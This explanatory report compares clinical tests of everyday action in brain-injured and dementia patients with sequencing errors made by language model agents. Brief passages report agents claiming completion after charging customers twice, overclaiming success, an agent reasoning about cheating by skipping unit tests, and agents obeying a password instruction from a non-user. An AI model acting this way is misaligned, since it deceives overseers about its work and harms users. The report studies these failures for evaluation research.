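# Classifying sequencing errors in language model agents with neuropsychological tests of everyday action

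## What are sequencing errors, and why compare agents with patients?

A sequencing error is any departure from the steps a task needs, such as leaving out a step, doing it too early, repeating it, adding a step that serves no purpose, or doing the right thing to the wrong object. Neuropsychologists, who study how brain damage changes thought and behaviour, record such errors by watching patients make toast, wrap a gift or pack a lunchbox. Language model agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by using software tools, make errors that look similar when written down. It is an open question whether the clinical categories can help engineers find out why an agent failed at a long task, or identify which failures cost somebody money.

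*The Goal Circuit Model* (Cooper, Ruh and Mareschal, 2013) divides sweetening a drink into six actions: open the sugar bowl, pick up a spoon, dip it in the sugar, empty it into the drink, stir, and discard the spoon. Someone who finishes all six while making coffee and then starts again at the sugar bowl will make the coffee too sweet, even though no movement was clumsy. Healthy people make this kind of error too. *Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) repeats a report, collected by the psychologist James Reason, from someone who began pouring a second kettle of boiling water into a pot of fresh tea, with no memory of having just made it.

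An agent can make an equivalent error when charging a customer for an invoice. It sends the charge to a billing service and gets back a timeout, meaning no answer arrived in time, so the charge may or may not have gone through. If the first charge did go through and the agent sends it again, the customer pays twice. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, studied this kind of failure in 25,930 attempts by agents running nine recent models on six simulated online services. In 90% of the attempts that produced a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed.

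Clinicians call the unwanted repetition of a completed action perseveration, and the term fits both cases. But similar errors can result from quite different gaps in information. The person making coffee has lost track of having added the sugar, and can't see it in the cup because it has dissolved. The agent's record still contains the first charge but not its outcome.

### Agents, runs and long tasks

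In this report, an agent is a language model that works towards a goal by taking actions with tools, such as a web browser, a payment service or a command line, and reading the results. A step is one action and its result. A subtask is a group of steps that achieves one part of the goal. For example, adding sugar is a subtask of making coffee, and billing one customer is a subtask of sending out the month's invoices.

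A run is the full step-by-step record of one attempt at a task (papers often say "trajectory"). *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what such a record should contain, including the prompts, any outside text that reached the model, the model's written reasoning and its actions. Clinicians have no comparable record of a patient's reasoning. But a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action, so the record is less of an advantage than it seems.

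Cooper and colleagues point out that people make more errors when moving from one subtask to the next than when moving within one, presumably because the same subtask is followed by different steps in different tasks. People sweeten both tea and coffee, for example. An agent that sends emails at the end of many different jobs faces a similar choice about what to do next, but that doesn't mean its errors cluster there.

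Researchers call a task long-horizon when it takes many steps that depend on one another, though they haven't agreed on a minimum number. One of Li's long-horizon tasks is rolling out an urgent software fix, which takes about ten writes (actions that change something) across five services. The chance of at least one error grows with the number of steps. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, independently of the others, it has only about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error.

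Agents in late 2026 are very capable when their environment works as expected. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, tested sixteen models on tasks in a simulated world of nine apps, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 passed 96.6% of them. Its pass rate fell to 56.0% when the researchers added four everyday hazards, such as a payment call that fails without indicating whether the money moved. The average across all sixteen models fell from 69.5% to 31.3%.

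### Slips, planning errors and violations

Psychologists who study errors start with what the person intended. Norman defines a slip as performing an action other than the intended one. Norman examined about 1,000 incidents, 200 of them from a personal collection. Many resemble the case of a driver who means to stop at the fish store, which is on almost the same route as home. At the critical turn, the thought of the detour is too weak, and the driver arrives home without fish. This is a capture error, in which a more habitual task replaces the intended one.

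Norman deliberately excluded errors in choosing a goal or working out how to reach it. Reason called these "mistakes", though "planning errors" is a plainer term. In Reason's 1990 definitions, which the University of New Mexico's *The "Science" of Human Error* reproduces for medical students, slips and lapses arise when a person carries out a sequence of actions or holds it in memory. Mistakes arise in judging what to aim for or how to achieve it, and they can happen even when every action goes to plan. The plan behind a slip may be good or bad, but slips are clearest when the plan was right and the action departed from it.

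A later chapter by Reason, *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, turns the distinction into a short series of questions. Did the person intend to act at all? If so, did the actions go as planned? If not, the error was a slip or lapse. If the actions did go as planned, did they achieve the goal? If not, the plan was probably wrong.

Violations need separate treatment, because the person knows the rule and departs from it on purpose. The companion chapter, *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, describes them as breaches that people usually intend, without intending the bad outcome that sometimes follows. The Chernobyl disaster drew Reason to the subject. The planners of the fatal experiment made mistakes, an operator let the reactor's power fall too low (a slip), and the operators then shut down one safety system after another to finish the test (violations). Sometimes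 a job cannot be done without breaking the rules. British Rail forbade shunters to stand between wagons that an engine was pushing together, but some couplings were so short that a shunter could fasten them only while the buffers were compressed.

The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. In *Errors and violations on the roads*, Reason, Manstead and colleagues (1990) raised the possibility that errors and violations have different psychological origins and call for different corrections. A reminder may help a driver who forgets to buy the fish, but it will do little for a shunter who knowingly breaks a rule to couple a wagon.

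Ezell and colleagues provide material for an example of each in agents. They imagine a coding agent adding payments to a web application. If the agent's plan includes code for handling errors but the finished program lacks it, the agent has made a slip. If the agent misunderstands what a subscription is, and so never plans to bill customers again when the next payment is due, it faithfully carries out a wrong plan. Their example of a violation comes from a real evaluation, in which an OpenAI agent's written reasoning contained a strategy for cheating by skipping the unit tests, the small automatic checks on parts of a program.

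All three agents leave something out. A scorer who saw only their actions would record three omissions and could not tell whether each came from an oversight, a misunderstanding or cheating.

Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive error" for flaws that an observer can see in an agent's behaviour, without assuming a human-like mind behind them. "Slip" and "violation" should be used in the same way. An agent's intended plan is whatever the user's instructions and its written reasoning specify. The double payment could fit any of the three categories. If the agent's reasoning included checking the customer's account before a second attempt, but the agent never checked, the error is a slip. If the agent reasoned that a timeout proved the charge had failed, the plan was wrong. If the instructions forbade resending without a check, and the agent set that rule aside in its reasoning to save time, it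 committed a violation. Some runs will contain too little reasoning to decide.

### Three claims about the clinical categories

Many benchmarks for agents compare the final state with the correct one and return a pass or a fail. Charging a customer twice, charging the wrong customer and forgetting a customer all count as the same fail. Worse, a flawed run can pass. Lia and Dipta added a second grader that checks the agent's call log and messages as well as the final state, and it can flag failures in runs that the original evaluator accepted.

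Clinicians face a similar problem when a patient cannot make a cup of coffee, because knowing only that the patient failed gives them little idea what to do next. They therefore score the steps and classify the errors, as in the Naturalistic Action Test (NAT), a standard test built around three everyday tasks. This report examines a proposal to analyze agents' runs in the same way. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have scored agents' own runs with a clinical action test. The closest work is *HelpMeOut* (2026), a benchmark for monitoring household tasks that takes its error labels from the clinical literature. The argument for the proposal therefore has to combine measurements of patients with measurements of agents made under other labels, and it connects the two by analogy.

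The proposal also conflates three claims: that the categories describe agents' errors, that they point to the causes of those errors, and that they predict harm. Any one of these could be true without the others.

Description is the least demanding of these, and in a loose sense it can hardly fail, because any faulty list of steps must differ from the correct list by items missing, added, moved or swapped. In a serious test, independent scorers should also give the same error the same label, and the labels should cover what most often goes wrong. There is reason to doubt the labels' coverage. In Lia and Dipta's tests, the most harmful single hazard was an instruction from someone other than the user, which caused agents to fail 42.2% of the tasks. In one case, the user has picked a new password and an acquaintance emails to suggest a different one. An agent that sets the acquaintance's password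 has performed the right action with the wrong object, so "object substitution" is accurate, but it leaves out the main problem, that the agent took orders from the wrong person. Overclaiming, which includes reporting success on an unfinished task, is hardly a sequencing error, yet the share of runs flagged for it rose from 27.4% to 61.4% when all the hazards were present.

The categories would be diagnostic if they identified the causes of errors, but the psychologists who founded this field had doubts that they did. Norman wrote that classifications by omission, commission and substitution "do not aid in understanding the underlying mechanisms", and sorted slips by their presumed source instead. His scheme groups skipping a step, repeating one and putting several in the wrong order together, as results of gradually losing track of what comes next. *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*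 describes how one type of error can have different causes, and one cause can lead to different types of error. An omission can begin while the plan is taking shape, while the intention waits in memory, during the action itself, or at a later check that fails to catch the gap. A person who returns to a task after an interruption may overestimate how far along it was and skip a step, or underestimate and repeat one.

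Li's experiments show the same problem in agents. In some attempts, the first request had gone through and only the reply was lost, so a quick check would reveal that the request had succeeded. The strongest models, when instructed to act exactly once, produced a duplicate in 0.5% of these attempts, and weaker models did so in 18%. When the first request was still in transit, the same check found nothing, and the strongest models produced a duplicate in 56% of attempts.

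Li proves that checking, however careful, cannot eliminate the second problem. The original charge may be lost for good or merely delayed, and until a delayed charge lands, every check finds no charge in either case. An agent that is certain to finish the job within some fixed time when the charge is lost must resend it within that time. It will then also resend a charge that is only delayed, and if the delay is long enough, the original arrives afterwards as a duplicate. Waiting helps only if someone knows the longest possible delay. The reliable fix is to change the tool. If the service accepts an idempotency key, a label that marks two requests as the same request, it can ignore the repeat. Offering such keys on every write cut the overall duplicate rate from 28% to 4%.

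"Perseveration" thus covers both an agent that resent a charge without checking and one that checked properly but had bad luck. The second agent may not have made an error at all, since Reason's 1990 definition excludes failures that come from "some chance agency". This doesn't refute the causal claim. A single repeated payment may be weak evidence of its cause, but a count over many runs could still make one cause more likely than another, especially if the scorer also records what information the agent had at the time.

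According to *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, the harm from a human error depends largely on circumstances and much less on the error's psychological origin. Commonplace absent-minded slips can have very different consequences. Switching on the kettle instead of the toaster is mildly embarrassing. In 1982, a bus driver in Wales took a double-decker along a route he normally drove with a single-decker, and a low railway bridge sheared off the top deck, killing six people.

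The services in Li's simulation differ in the same way. Repeating a database update that sets a field to a given value changes nothing. A second email cannot be recalled. A second charge can be refunded, but Li still counts the duplicate because the customer paid twice for a while. To predict the damage from a repetition, a scorer would first need to know whether the action was safe to repeat.

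## How do clinicians test and score everyday action?

*Instruction Manual for the Naturalistic Action Test* (Schwartz, Buxbaum and colleagues, 2001) lists the steps that earn credit and the actions that count as errors for each of the NAT's three tasks, so clinicians rarely have to judge whether a particular repetition matters. Naturalistic action here means learned behaviour that uses objects, in a sequence, to reach an everyday goal. The test grew out of a decade of research in Philadelphia on people with strokes, brain injuries and dementia, whose errors ranged from leaving a container open to leaving the stove on or taking the wrong medicine.

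Older rating scales record how much help a patient needs, and the ratings mostly reflect weak or paralysed limbs. The NAT tries to keep physical weakness from affecting the score. An examiner will unscrew a lid for a patient with a weak hand once the patient has made the intention clear, for example by reaching for the jar. The examiner gives this help whether the intended action is right or wrong.

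### The three tasks

The patient sits in the opening of a U-shaped table, with objects on three sides. The first task is to make one slice of toast with butter and jam, and a cup of instant coffee with milk and sugar. The table holds exactly what the task requires. The second task is to wrap a doll as a present, with four distractors among the useful objects: pruning shears, electrical tape, a stapler and a paper bag. In the third task, the patient packs a child's lunchbox with a sandwich, a snack and a drink, and then a schoolbag with school supplies. The knives and the thermos's lid and cup are in a drawer, mixed with a screwdriver, a toothbrush, ice tongs and other clutter. The tasks get harder in that order, and patients in the validation study averaged 4.55, 3.35 and 2.95 points out of six.

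Before each task, the examiner shows the patient pictures of the finished result, reads out the instructions and asks the patient to repeat them. A patient who says only "I am going to make coffee" is reminded of the milk and sugar and has to repeat those too. If the patient then leaves out the milk, the scorer can rule out that they missed the instruction. But repeating an instruction doesn't prove that the patient still knows how to carry it out. In *Cognitive neuropsychological and neuroanatomic predictors of naturalistic action performance*, Thibault, Wong and Buxbaum (2025) analysed Naturalistic Action Test (NAT) results from 51 people with left-hemisphere strokes, who had also pointed to each object as the examiner named it during a familiarization phase.

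In the third task, the patient packs a lunchbox and then a schoolbag, and must ring a bell under the table after finishing each one. A patient who touches an object for the schoolbag before the first ring loses the point, even if they ring the bell later.

Once the patient starts, the examiner answers questions and complaints with a stock reply, "Everything you need is out here. Just do the best you can." Requests to hear the instructions again get the same reply, because Schwartz and colleagues did not want to favour people who are more willing to ask. If the patient spends a minute toying with objects or behaving unproductively in some other way, the examiner repeats the instructions. If the patient is stuck on one part of the task for a minute, the examiner says, "Why don't you try something else?" The examiner stops the task after three such minutes in a row, five in total, or half an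 hour overall.

### Steps and errors

Scorers give each patient two scores. The accomplishment score is the percentage of required steps that the patient has completed by the end. The first task has six steps, the second has four and the third has ten, including the two rings of the bell. The error score counts specific errors as they happen, even if the patient later corrects them. For example, a patient who closes the gift box without the doll, then notices and puts the doll in, gets credit for the step, but the error still counts. If the patient never notices, the error counts and the patient gets no credit for the step.

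Scorers count only the errors on the list. For toast and coffee, these include toasting more than one slice, using sugar instead of butter or jam, adding a condiment again after doing something else, using fingers instead of cutlery, and doing the toast steps out of order. Fumbling and untidy wrapping do not count. In a few cases, the scorer still has to guess why the patient did something. For example, shutting the empty gift box is not an error if the patient does it to see whether the paper fits and puts the doll in afterwards.

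The two records combine into a score from 0 to 6 for each task, and up to 18 for the whole test. The *NAT Breakfast Task Evaluation sheet*, an adaptation from Konstanz in Germany, illustrates the weighting. Its breakfast task includes tea and has seven steps. A patient who completes all seven gets 6 points with at most one error and 5 with more. A patient who misses one step gets 4 or 3, again depending on errors. Missing a step therefore lowers the score by two points, while extra errors lower it by only one, however many there are.

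### Ten kinds of error

The NAT's short list of errors came from a longer research instrument, the Multi-Level Action Test (MLAT), which drew on close study of individual patients. *D1.2 Literature Review*, a survey by Hermsdörfer, Wing and colleagues for a European rehabilitation project, describes the 1991 case of HH, who had damage to both frontal lobes. HH put butter into coffee and coffee grounds into oatmeal, and repeatedly turned the tap on and off while brushing teeth. To record such errors, Schwartz's team broke each task into the smallest acts that achieve a concrete result, such as opening the milk, and grouped those acts into subgoals, such as adding milk. A coder could then tell whether a patient had left out a single act or a whole subgoal.

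The team's first scheme had six kinds of error: wrong place, wrong object, wrong tool, acting too early, omission and poor quality. By 1998 they were first dividing errors into omissions and commissions, then listing order errors, additions, perseverations and other types under commissions. *Naturalistic action impairment in closed-head injury* (Schwartz et al., 1998) compared 30 patients with 18 controls on tasks of graded complexity, and the patients made more errors even on the simple ones.

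Scoring requires a correct sequence to compare with. Humphreys and Forde, whose work Hermsdörfer and colleagues also describe, established the correct sequences by asking 45 healthy people to describe the steps of tasks such as making tea or posting a letter. The descriptions were very similar, but they might vary more for less ordinary tasks.

The *Comprehensive Error Score*, an optional scoring sheet for the NAT, restores much of the MLAT's detail. Scorers work from video and choose among nearly 200 specific errors of ten kinds. The last column of the table below gives the number of specific errors listed for each kind across the whole test.

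| Kind | What counts | Kitchen example | Errors listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step omission | Leaving out a step, usually at the end of a sequence, or a whole subtask | Never adding milk to the coffee | 35 |
| Anticipation/omission | Skipping a step in mid-sequence and doing a later one | Switching on the toaster with no bread in it | 33 |
| Perseveration | Going on with an action too long, repeating a step or doubling the materials | Stirring the coffee on and on | 16 |
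| Reversal | Doing steps or subtasks in the opposite order | Stirring the mug, then adding the coffee | 17 |
| Substitution | Using a related object in place of the right one | Pouring milk into the sugar bowl | 27 |
| Gesture | Using the right object with the wrong grip or movement | Pouring milk from the side of the jug, not the spout | 16 |
| Spatial estimation | Badly misjudging how much material will cover something | Tearing off too little foil for the sandwich | 4 |
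| Tool omission | Acting without the tool | Spreading butter with a finger | 10 |
| Action addition | Doing something that fits neither the task nor another kind of error | Eating the cheese slices meant for the sandwich | No fixed list |
| Quality | Doing a step too much, too little or inexactly | Adding more than four spoonfuls of sugar | No fixed list |

Anticipation/omission and reversal are both order errors, and they overlap. Someone who spreads jam on the toast and then butter on top has reversed two steps. This is also an anticipation/omission, because that category covers doing a later step before an earlier one, whether or not the skipped step follows. The score sheet lists the two errors separately, so scorers need a convention for such cases. A study's count of "omissions" also depends on whether it includes steps that a patient skipped mid-sequence.

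On this sheet, perseveration covers more than repeating a finished action. It also includes taking two slices of bread at once, though the patient might only have forgotten the word "single". The sheet has no row for capture errors, such as Norman's driver who goes home without the fish. It sorts errors by how they look, and calling something a capture error means saying that a habit caused it.

Other researchers have divided errors differently. Cooper (2007), in *Tool use and related errors in ideational apraxia*, uses a scheme from Rumiati and colleagues that separates using an object for an action that belongs to another tool, such as hammering with a saw, from doing roughly the right action in the wrong way, such as pressing a knife through an orange as if it were butter. The scheme also separates acting in completely the wrong place from acting on the wrong part of the right object.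 One of Rumiati's two patients averaged 5.75 errors of this last kind over ten simple tasks, and the other made none. A coarser scheme would have hidden this difference, although Cooper warns that it may reflect how severely each patient was affected rather than two different faults.

### Scoring one breakfast

A patient might take two slices of bread from the bag and toast both. While the bread toasts, they spoon coffee and then sugar into the mug of warm water. When the toast is ready, they spread jam on a slice, put butter over the jam, and add another spoonful of sugar to the mug. They stir with a knife and say they have finished, but they have not added the milk.

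| Event | NAT | Comprehensive Error Score |
|---|---|---|
| Two slices of bread | One error | Two perseverations (taking out and toasting) |
| Jam before butter | One order error | One reversal |
| More sugar after the toast | One perseveration | No matching line |
| Stirring with a knife | No error | One substitution |
| No milk | One step lost | One step omission |

Assuming the NAT's three coffee steps are adding coffee, sugar and milk, the patient has completed five of six steps (83%) and made three errors. Scored on the longer sheet, they have made five errors. Under the Konstanz weighting, one missing step and more than one error would earn 3 out of 6 points.

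The two systems differ on how to score adding sugar twice. The NAT manual uses a second sugaring after an intervening action as its example of perseveration. The longer sheet defines perseveration broadly enough to cover this, but its list for coffee mentions only adding coffee and stirring, and it counts sugar as a quality error only above four spoonfuls. A standard clinical scoring sheet therefore has no obvious category for the over-sweetened coffee that psychologists often use as an illustration. Anyone who borrows these categories also has to borrow the detailed lists or write new ones, because the category names alone don't determine the score.

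### Why raw counts mislead

The sheet lists 35 possible step omissions and only 16 possible gesture errors. A patient who made errors entirely at random would therefore seem to have a particular problem with omissions. Schwartz and colleagues recommend an opportunity-adjusted error rate, which they call the standardized error rate:

rate = (errors of one kind ÷ errors of that kind listed on the sheet) × 100

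A patient who makes 7 of 35 possible step omissions and 4 of 16 possible gesture errors has rates of 20 (7/35 × 100) and 25 (4/16 × 100). The patient makes more omissions but has a higher rate of gesture errors. No one can list every possible action addition, so the manual suggests dividing the number of additions by the number of objects on the table.

The rate can in principle exceed 100, because a scorer may tick the same line several times, so it is not a probability. A single error also changes the rate more when the list is short. One spatial-estimation error gives a rate of 25, while one step omission gives 2.9. In the invented breakfast, two perseverations out of seven possible ones give 28.6, but both ticks come from the same two slices of bread.

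Omissions also remove chances to make other errors. A patient who never starts the toast makes five step omissions and can no longer butter it with a spoon or put the jam on first. The divisor still includes those lost chances, so the adjusted rates of commission errors will be too low for patients who omit many steps. A fairer divisor would count only the chances the patient reached, but it would differ for every performance.

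### Reliability and validity

*The Naturalistic Action Test* (Schwartz, Segal and colleagues, 2002) reports results for 100 rehabilitation patients and 28 controls. According to the manual, 45 of the patients had right-hemisphere strokes, 30 had left-hemisphere strokes and 25 had traumatic brain injuries. The patients averaged 10.9 points out of 18 and the controls 17.3. No control scored below 14, and 71% had perfect scores. Two-thirds of the patients scored below the control range, and the other third scored within it.

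Patients made 4.3 errors on average, compared with 0.43 for controls. Sequencing errors in making toast or using condiments were among those that best distinguished patients from controls. Of the patients with the lowest total scores, 34% made at least one of these errors, compared with 4% of controls.

To test whether scorers agree, the researchers had a fairly inexperienced clinician score 20 patients live while an experienced coder scored the videos. For the accomplishment score, the median weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, was 0.98 out of 1. The two scorers agreed on whether a patient had made a given error in a median of 98% of cases, with a range from 70% to 100%. This percentage is less impressive than it looks because most patients don't make most errors, so two scorers can agree very often just by both recording no error.

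Cooper reports that Hartmann and colleagues watched patients make filter coffee and assemble a tape recorder but scored only the completed steps, mainly because raters had trouble agreeing on the errors. Detailed lists and trained raters seem to help. In *To err is human, to monitor divine* (Bettcher, Giovannetti and colleagues, 2011), two raters judged from video whether people with dementia had noticed and corrected their errors. The raters agreed 97.8% of the time, with a kappa of 0.95.

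The NAT also predicts how independently patients live after discharge. Six months after discharge, the researchers assessed 48 of the patients with a standard measure of independence at home and in the community. Scores on this measure had a correlation of 0.58 with the NAT scores from the hospital, so the NAT accounted for about a third of the variation between patients. It predicted independence better than the cognitive part of a common disability scale or any single attention test. A second NAT given at the follow-up did only slightly better, with a correlation of 0.64.

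But that prediction comes from the total score, so it doesn't show that someone who makes order errors fares differently from someone who repeats steps. A comparison of the two scoring systems in 46 patients also suggests that sorting errors into the ten kinds adds little to identifying who is impaired. The longer sheet recorded about twice as many errors, yet the two scores correlated at −0.83 (negative because one counts errors and the other success), and in 83% of cases they agreed on whether a patient was impaired. Sorting errors from video is worth the extra work only if the pattern of errors is informative in its own right.

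### What the NAT does not measure

Neither scoring system counts errors that a patient stops in time, such as picking up the pruning shears but then putting them down and taking the scissors. Bettcher and colleagues call these microslips and included them in the error count in their study of 38 people with mild to moderate dementia. Kaplan, McKniff and colleagues (2026), in *The Virtual Kitchen Challenge—Version 2*, note that counting them makes the test more sensitive to mild difficulties but requires video, detailed instructions and trained coders.

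The NAT doesn't score whether people notice their errors either. Earlier studies cited by Bettcher and colleagues found that people with dementia detected only 20% to 34% of their errors in everyday tasks, although in one of these studies they corrected 76% of those they detected. Bettcher's team then laid out the objects in order of use, moved the distractors away from the useful objects, and put a bell at the end with the words "check your work". With these changes, patients made fewer errors but did not notice a larger share of them. An error score therefore depends on the table layout as well as the person, which is why the manual fixes the position of every object.

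The score also doesn't depend on an error's consequences. Nothing on the table is dangerous, but making a second slice of toast, which only wastes bread, counts as one error, the same as packing the thermos in the lunchbox without juice, which would leave a child without a drink.

Speed doesn't count towards the NAT score, but it does in a touchscreen test that Kaplan and colleagues modelled on the NAT and tried on 236 older adults. The computer records completion time, the number of touches, the share of time with no finger on the screen, and any contact with distractors. These scores correlated with performance of the same tasks with real objects, with correlations of up to 0.64 in absolute value. The automation saves labour largely by leaving out error classification, so the computer does not report whether an extra touch was a perseveration, a substitution or just a clumsy tap.

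Finally, the NAT uses familiar tasks with a clear end. Some people with frontal-lobe damage do well on standard tests but struggle when they have to organise a day. Shallice and Burgess designed the Multiple Errands Test in 1991 for this problem, and compared three such patients with nine controls in a small shopping area. Participants had to buy things, collect information and be somewhere on time, in whatever order they chose, while obeying rules such as spending as little as possible.

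Each shopping centre needs its own version of the Multiple Errands Test, so scores from different places are hard to compare. *Developing and Validating a Big-Store Multiple Errands Test* (Antoniak, Clores and colleagues, 2019) presents a version that fits any large department store. A participant gets $10, a list of tasks and nine rules. The tasks include buying a toothbrush, copying a magazine headline, returning something to customer service and meeting the examiner at a set time. Scorers give one point for each omitted task, partial failure and broken rule, so higher scores mean worse performance. When two raters scored 14 healthy adults, their agreement coefficients were 0.92 to 0.99 for everything except how often people used strategies such as asking for help.

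Participants lose one point for each broken rule, whether it was a slip or a violation. But Antoniak and colleagues interview participants about their errors afterwards and record the answers, which gives clinicians some evidence of what they meant to do.

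## Does the kind of error reveal its cause in patients?

Neuropsychologists disagree about whether they can infer the underlying fault from a patient's errors. In the late 1990s, Myrna Schwartz and colleagues, who developed the NAT, concluded that very different kinds of brain damage leave people short of the same general mental resources. On this resource account, the mix of errors depends mostly on how severe the shortage is.

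Tania Giovannetti, who published with Schwartz and then ran many studies at Temple University, came to think that at least two faults cause these errors. According to the omission-commission account, people leave steps out (omissions) mainly because of poor episodic memory, which is memory for particular events, such as hearing the instructions. They do steps wrongly (commissions) mainly because of weak executive control, which is the ability to direct attention, keep to a plan and suppress distractions.

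### A shortage of general resources

The Soviet neuropsychologist Alexander Luria attributed disorganised everyday action to failures of executive control, which many theorists locate in the frontal lobes. Schwartz's team designed their 1998 head-injury study to test frontal-lobe theories. The patients left out a higher proportion of actions than controls, but otherwise the two groups made a very similar mix of errors. In a second experiment, patients who had performed within the normal range did the same routine tasks under more taxing conditions, and they too made more errors than controls.

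The patients with head injuries mostly made ordinary errors, but more often. If the injury had broken a specific mechanism for organising action, they should have made distinctive errors. A general reduction in cognitive capacity explains the pattern more easily, because someone with slightly reduced capacity can cope until a task demands more than they have left.

A year later, Schwartz, Buxbaum and colleagues (1999), in *Naturalistic action production following right hemisphere stroke*, tested 30 right-hemisphere stroke patients not selected for problems with everyday action. These patients made errors at a higher rate than the head-injury group, and the two groups had strong similarities. The high rate surprised the researchers because earlier work had led them to expect such errors after head injuries and left-hemisphere strokes. When they studied left-hemisphere patients, they found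 them no more prone to errors than the other patients after adjusting for severity.

Many people with right-hemisphere strokes have neglect, a tendency to ignore one side of space, usually the left. Schwartz and colleagues found that patients with worse neglect made more errors, but not only with objects on the left of the table, so overlooking objects on that side doesn't fully explain the errors. Neglect may also have been a sign of a wider loss of attention, as the resource account requires.

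*Naturalistic action impairments in dementia* (Giovannetti, Libon and colleagues, 2002) extended the account to 51 people with dementia. A measure of overall cognitive functioning predicted their errors better than tests of executive control or of knowledge about objects and words. The pattern of errors resembled that in the stroke and head-injury studies. Schwartz was a co-author, and Giovannetti then also favoured limited resources as the explanation.

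But different faults can produce similar errors. All these groups worked on much the same tasks, and the dementia study found that a task's demands affected both the kind and the number of errors people made. Part of the resemblance between patient groups may therefore come from shared tasks, such as making toast and packing a lunchbox. Overall measures of cognition are also hard to interpret as measures of a single resource, because they usually combine scores on questions about memory, language and attention.

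A single shortage should also affect a patient in every demanding task. Bieńkiewicz, Brandi and colleagues (2015), in *The complexity of the relationship between neuropsychological deficits and impairment*, asked 38 people with left-hemisphere strokes and 17 with right-hemisphere strokes to make two cups of tea and to file two sheets of paper. Failure rates ranged from 37% to 55%, yet patients' performance on one task was unrelated to their performance on the other. The filing task has few steps, so its scores may have been too coarse to show a modest link, but a strong common shortage should still have been visible.

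### Why omissions increase with severity

The resource account has one clear success, in that omissions make up a growing share of errors as impairment gets worse. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis gave the NAT's lunchbox and schoolbag task to 77 older adults, some healthy and others with very mild or mild Alzheimer's disease. They scored omissions and commission errors as rates, adjusted for the number of opportunities to make each kind of error.

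| Group | People | Omission rate | Commission rate | Average share of errors that were omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 34 | 4.9 | 10.7 | 19% |
| Very mild Alzheimer's | 31 | 12.6 | 14.6 | 35% |
| Mild Alzheimer's | 12 | 36.7 | 25.7 | 57% |

The omission rate rose more than sevenfold from the healthy group to the group with mild Alzheimer's, while the commission rate rose about two and a half times. According to the resource account, a person slightly short of resources still attempts the whole task but packs the biscuits before wrapping them, while someone severely short of resources leaves the biscuits out entirely.

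Some of this increase comes from the scoring. Someone who gives up on the sandwich is scored as making several omissions and, even in the adjusted rates, seems to make fewer commission errors. The share of omissions therefore rises partly because people abandon whole subtasks, whatever the cause.

The same data also fit the omission-commission account. Memory gets worse as Alzheimer's disease advances, so people who omit more steps because they are more impaired usually also have worse memory. To separate the two accounts, researchers need people who are equally impaired overall but have different cognitive weaknesses.

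### Separate causes for omissions and commission errors

Giovannetti's group argued in *Coffee with jelly or unbuttered toast* (2008), a study of 70 people with Alzheimer's disease, that a shortage of a single resource does not explain all errors. They used principal component analysis, which finds groups of scores that rise and fall together across people. If one resource governed all errors, people who omitted many steps should also have made many commission errors, and a single component should have captured both. The researchers concluded that the two kinds of error were separable and proposed that only omissions depend on general resources.

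In a 2007 experiment, Giovannetti, Schwartz and Buxbaum had healthy young adults carry out everyday actions with either full or divided attention. The participants made more commission errors when their attention was divided. This shows that a shortage of attention can cause commission errors, which correlations in patients cannot establish. But both accounts can explain the result, since dividing attention weakens executive control and also uses up general resources.

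Comparisons between diagnoses are more useful. In *Everyday action in dementia*, Giovannetti, Schmidt and colleagues (2006) gave the NAT to 25 people with vascular dementia, which results from damage to the brain's blood supply, and 23 with Alzheimer's disease. People with vascular dementia tend to have weaker executive control, while memory loss is more prominent in Alzheimer's. The groups did not differ in dementia severity or overall impairment on the NAT, but the vascular group made 3.3 errors on average and the Alzheimer's group made 1.6. If errors depended on severity alone, the two averages should have been close.

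That study also includes a result that fits poorly with the omission-commission account. When conspicuous distractors were on the table, people with vascular dementia completed only 74.0% of the steps, compared with 91.3% for those with Alzheimer's. The researchers suspected that weak executive control made the distractors harder to ignore. If so, weak executive control was causing omissions in the vascular group.

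Parkinson's disease provides the strongest evidence that severity does not determine the mix of errors. *Everyday Action Impairment in Parkinson's Disease Dementia* (Giovannetti, Britnell and colleagues, 2012) compared 20 people with Parkinson's dementia, 20 with Parkinson's but no dementia, and 20 with Alzheimer's. The people with Parkinson's dementia were about as impaired overall as those with Alzheimer's, but a larger share of their errors were commissions and a smaller share were omissions. They were more impaired than the people with Parkinson's alone, but the mix of errors did not detectably differ between these two groups. The resource account would predict a similar mix in the first comparison and a different mix in the second. However, with only 20 people in each group, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate difference.

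Their analysis of individual scores supported the omission-commission account less clearly. Tests of episodic memory predicted omissions, as expected under that account. Executive control predicted commission errors, but so did the general severity of dementia, which contradicts the 2008 proposal that only omissions depend on general resources.

The account fits the evidence even less well outside dementia. Devlin, Giovannetti and colleagues (2014), in *Commissions and Omissions Are Dissociable Aspects of Everyday Action Impairment in Schizophrenia*, tested 54 people with schizophrenia or a related disorder. Omissions again formed a component separate from some of the commission errors, but neither component was distinctively linked to any particular cognitive test. Evidently, the two kinds of error can vary separately without memory explaining one and executive control the other.

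The Washington University study supports the same conclusion. Its participants also took tests of working memory, the capacity to hold and manipulate information for a few seconds. The researchers expected working memory to matter for commission errors. Participants with poorer working memory did make more commission errors (a correlation of −0.28), but the correlation with omissions was stronger (−0.46). Five measures, including working memory and the stage of dementia, together explained 42% of the variation in omissions but only 12% of the variation in commission errors, which was too little to rule out chance.

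One of those measures did predict omissions beyond what the stage of dementia could explain. Participants watched films of everyday activities, such as someone making breakfast, and pressed a key whenever they thought one meaningful part had ended and another had begun. People whose divisions differed more from everyone else's omitted more steps when packing the lunchbox. Difficulty seeing how an activity divides into parts may make it harder to complete them all, though the correlation cannot show which problem came first.

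The researchers also had brain scans for 55 participants. Those with smaller medial temporal lobes, which include the hippocampus and are important for memory, omitted more steps. This link disappeared when the researchers controlled for the stage of dementia, so the scans don't show whether memory loss or the general severity of the dementia explains the omissions. Participants with a smaller anterior cingulate cortex, which helps people hold back unwanted responses, made more action additions, and this link remained after controlling for stage.

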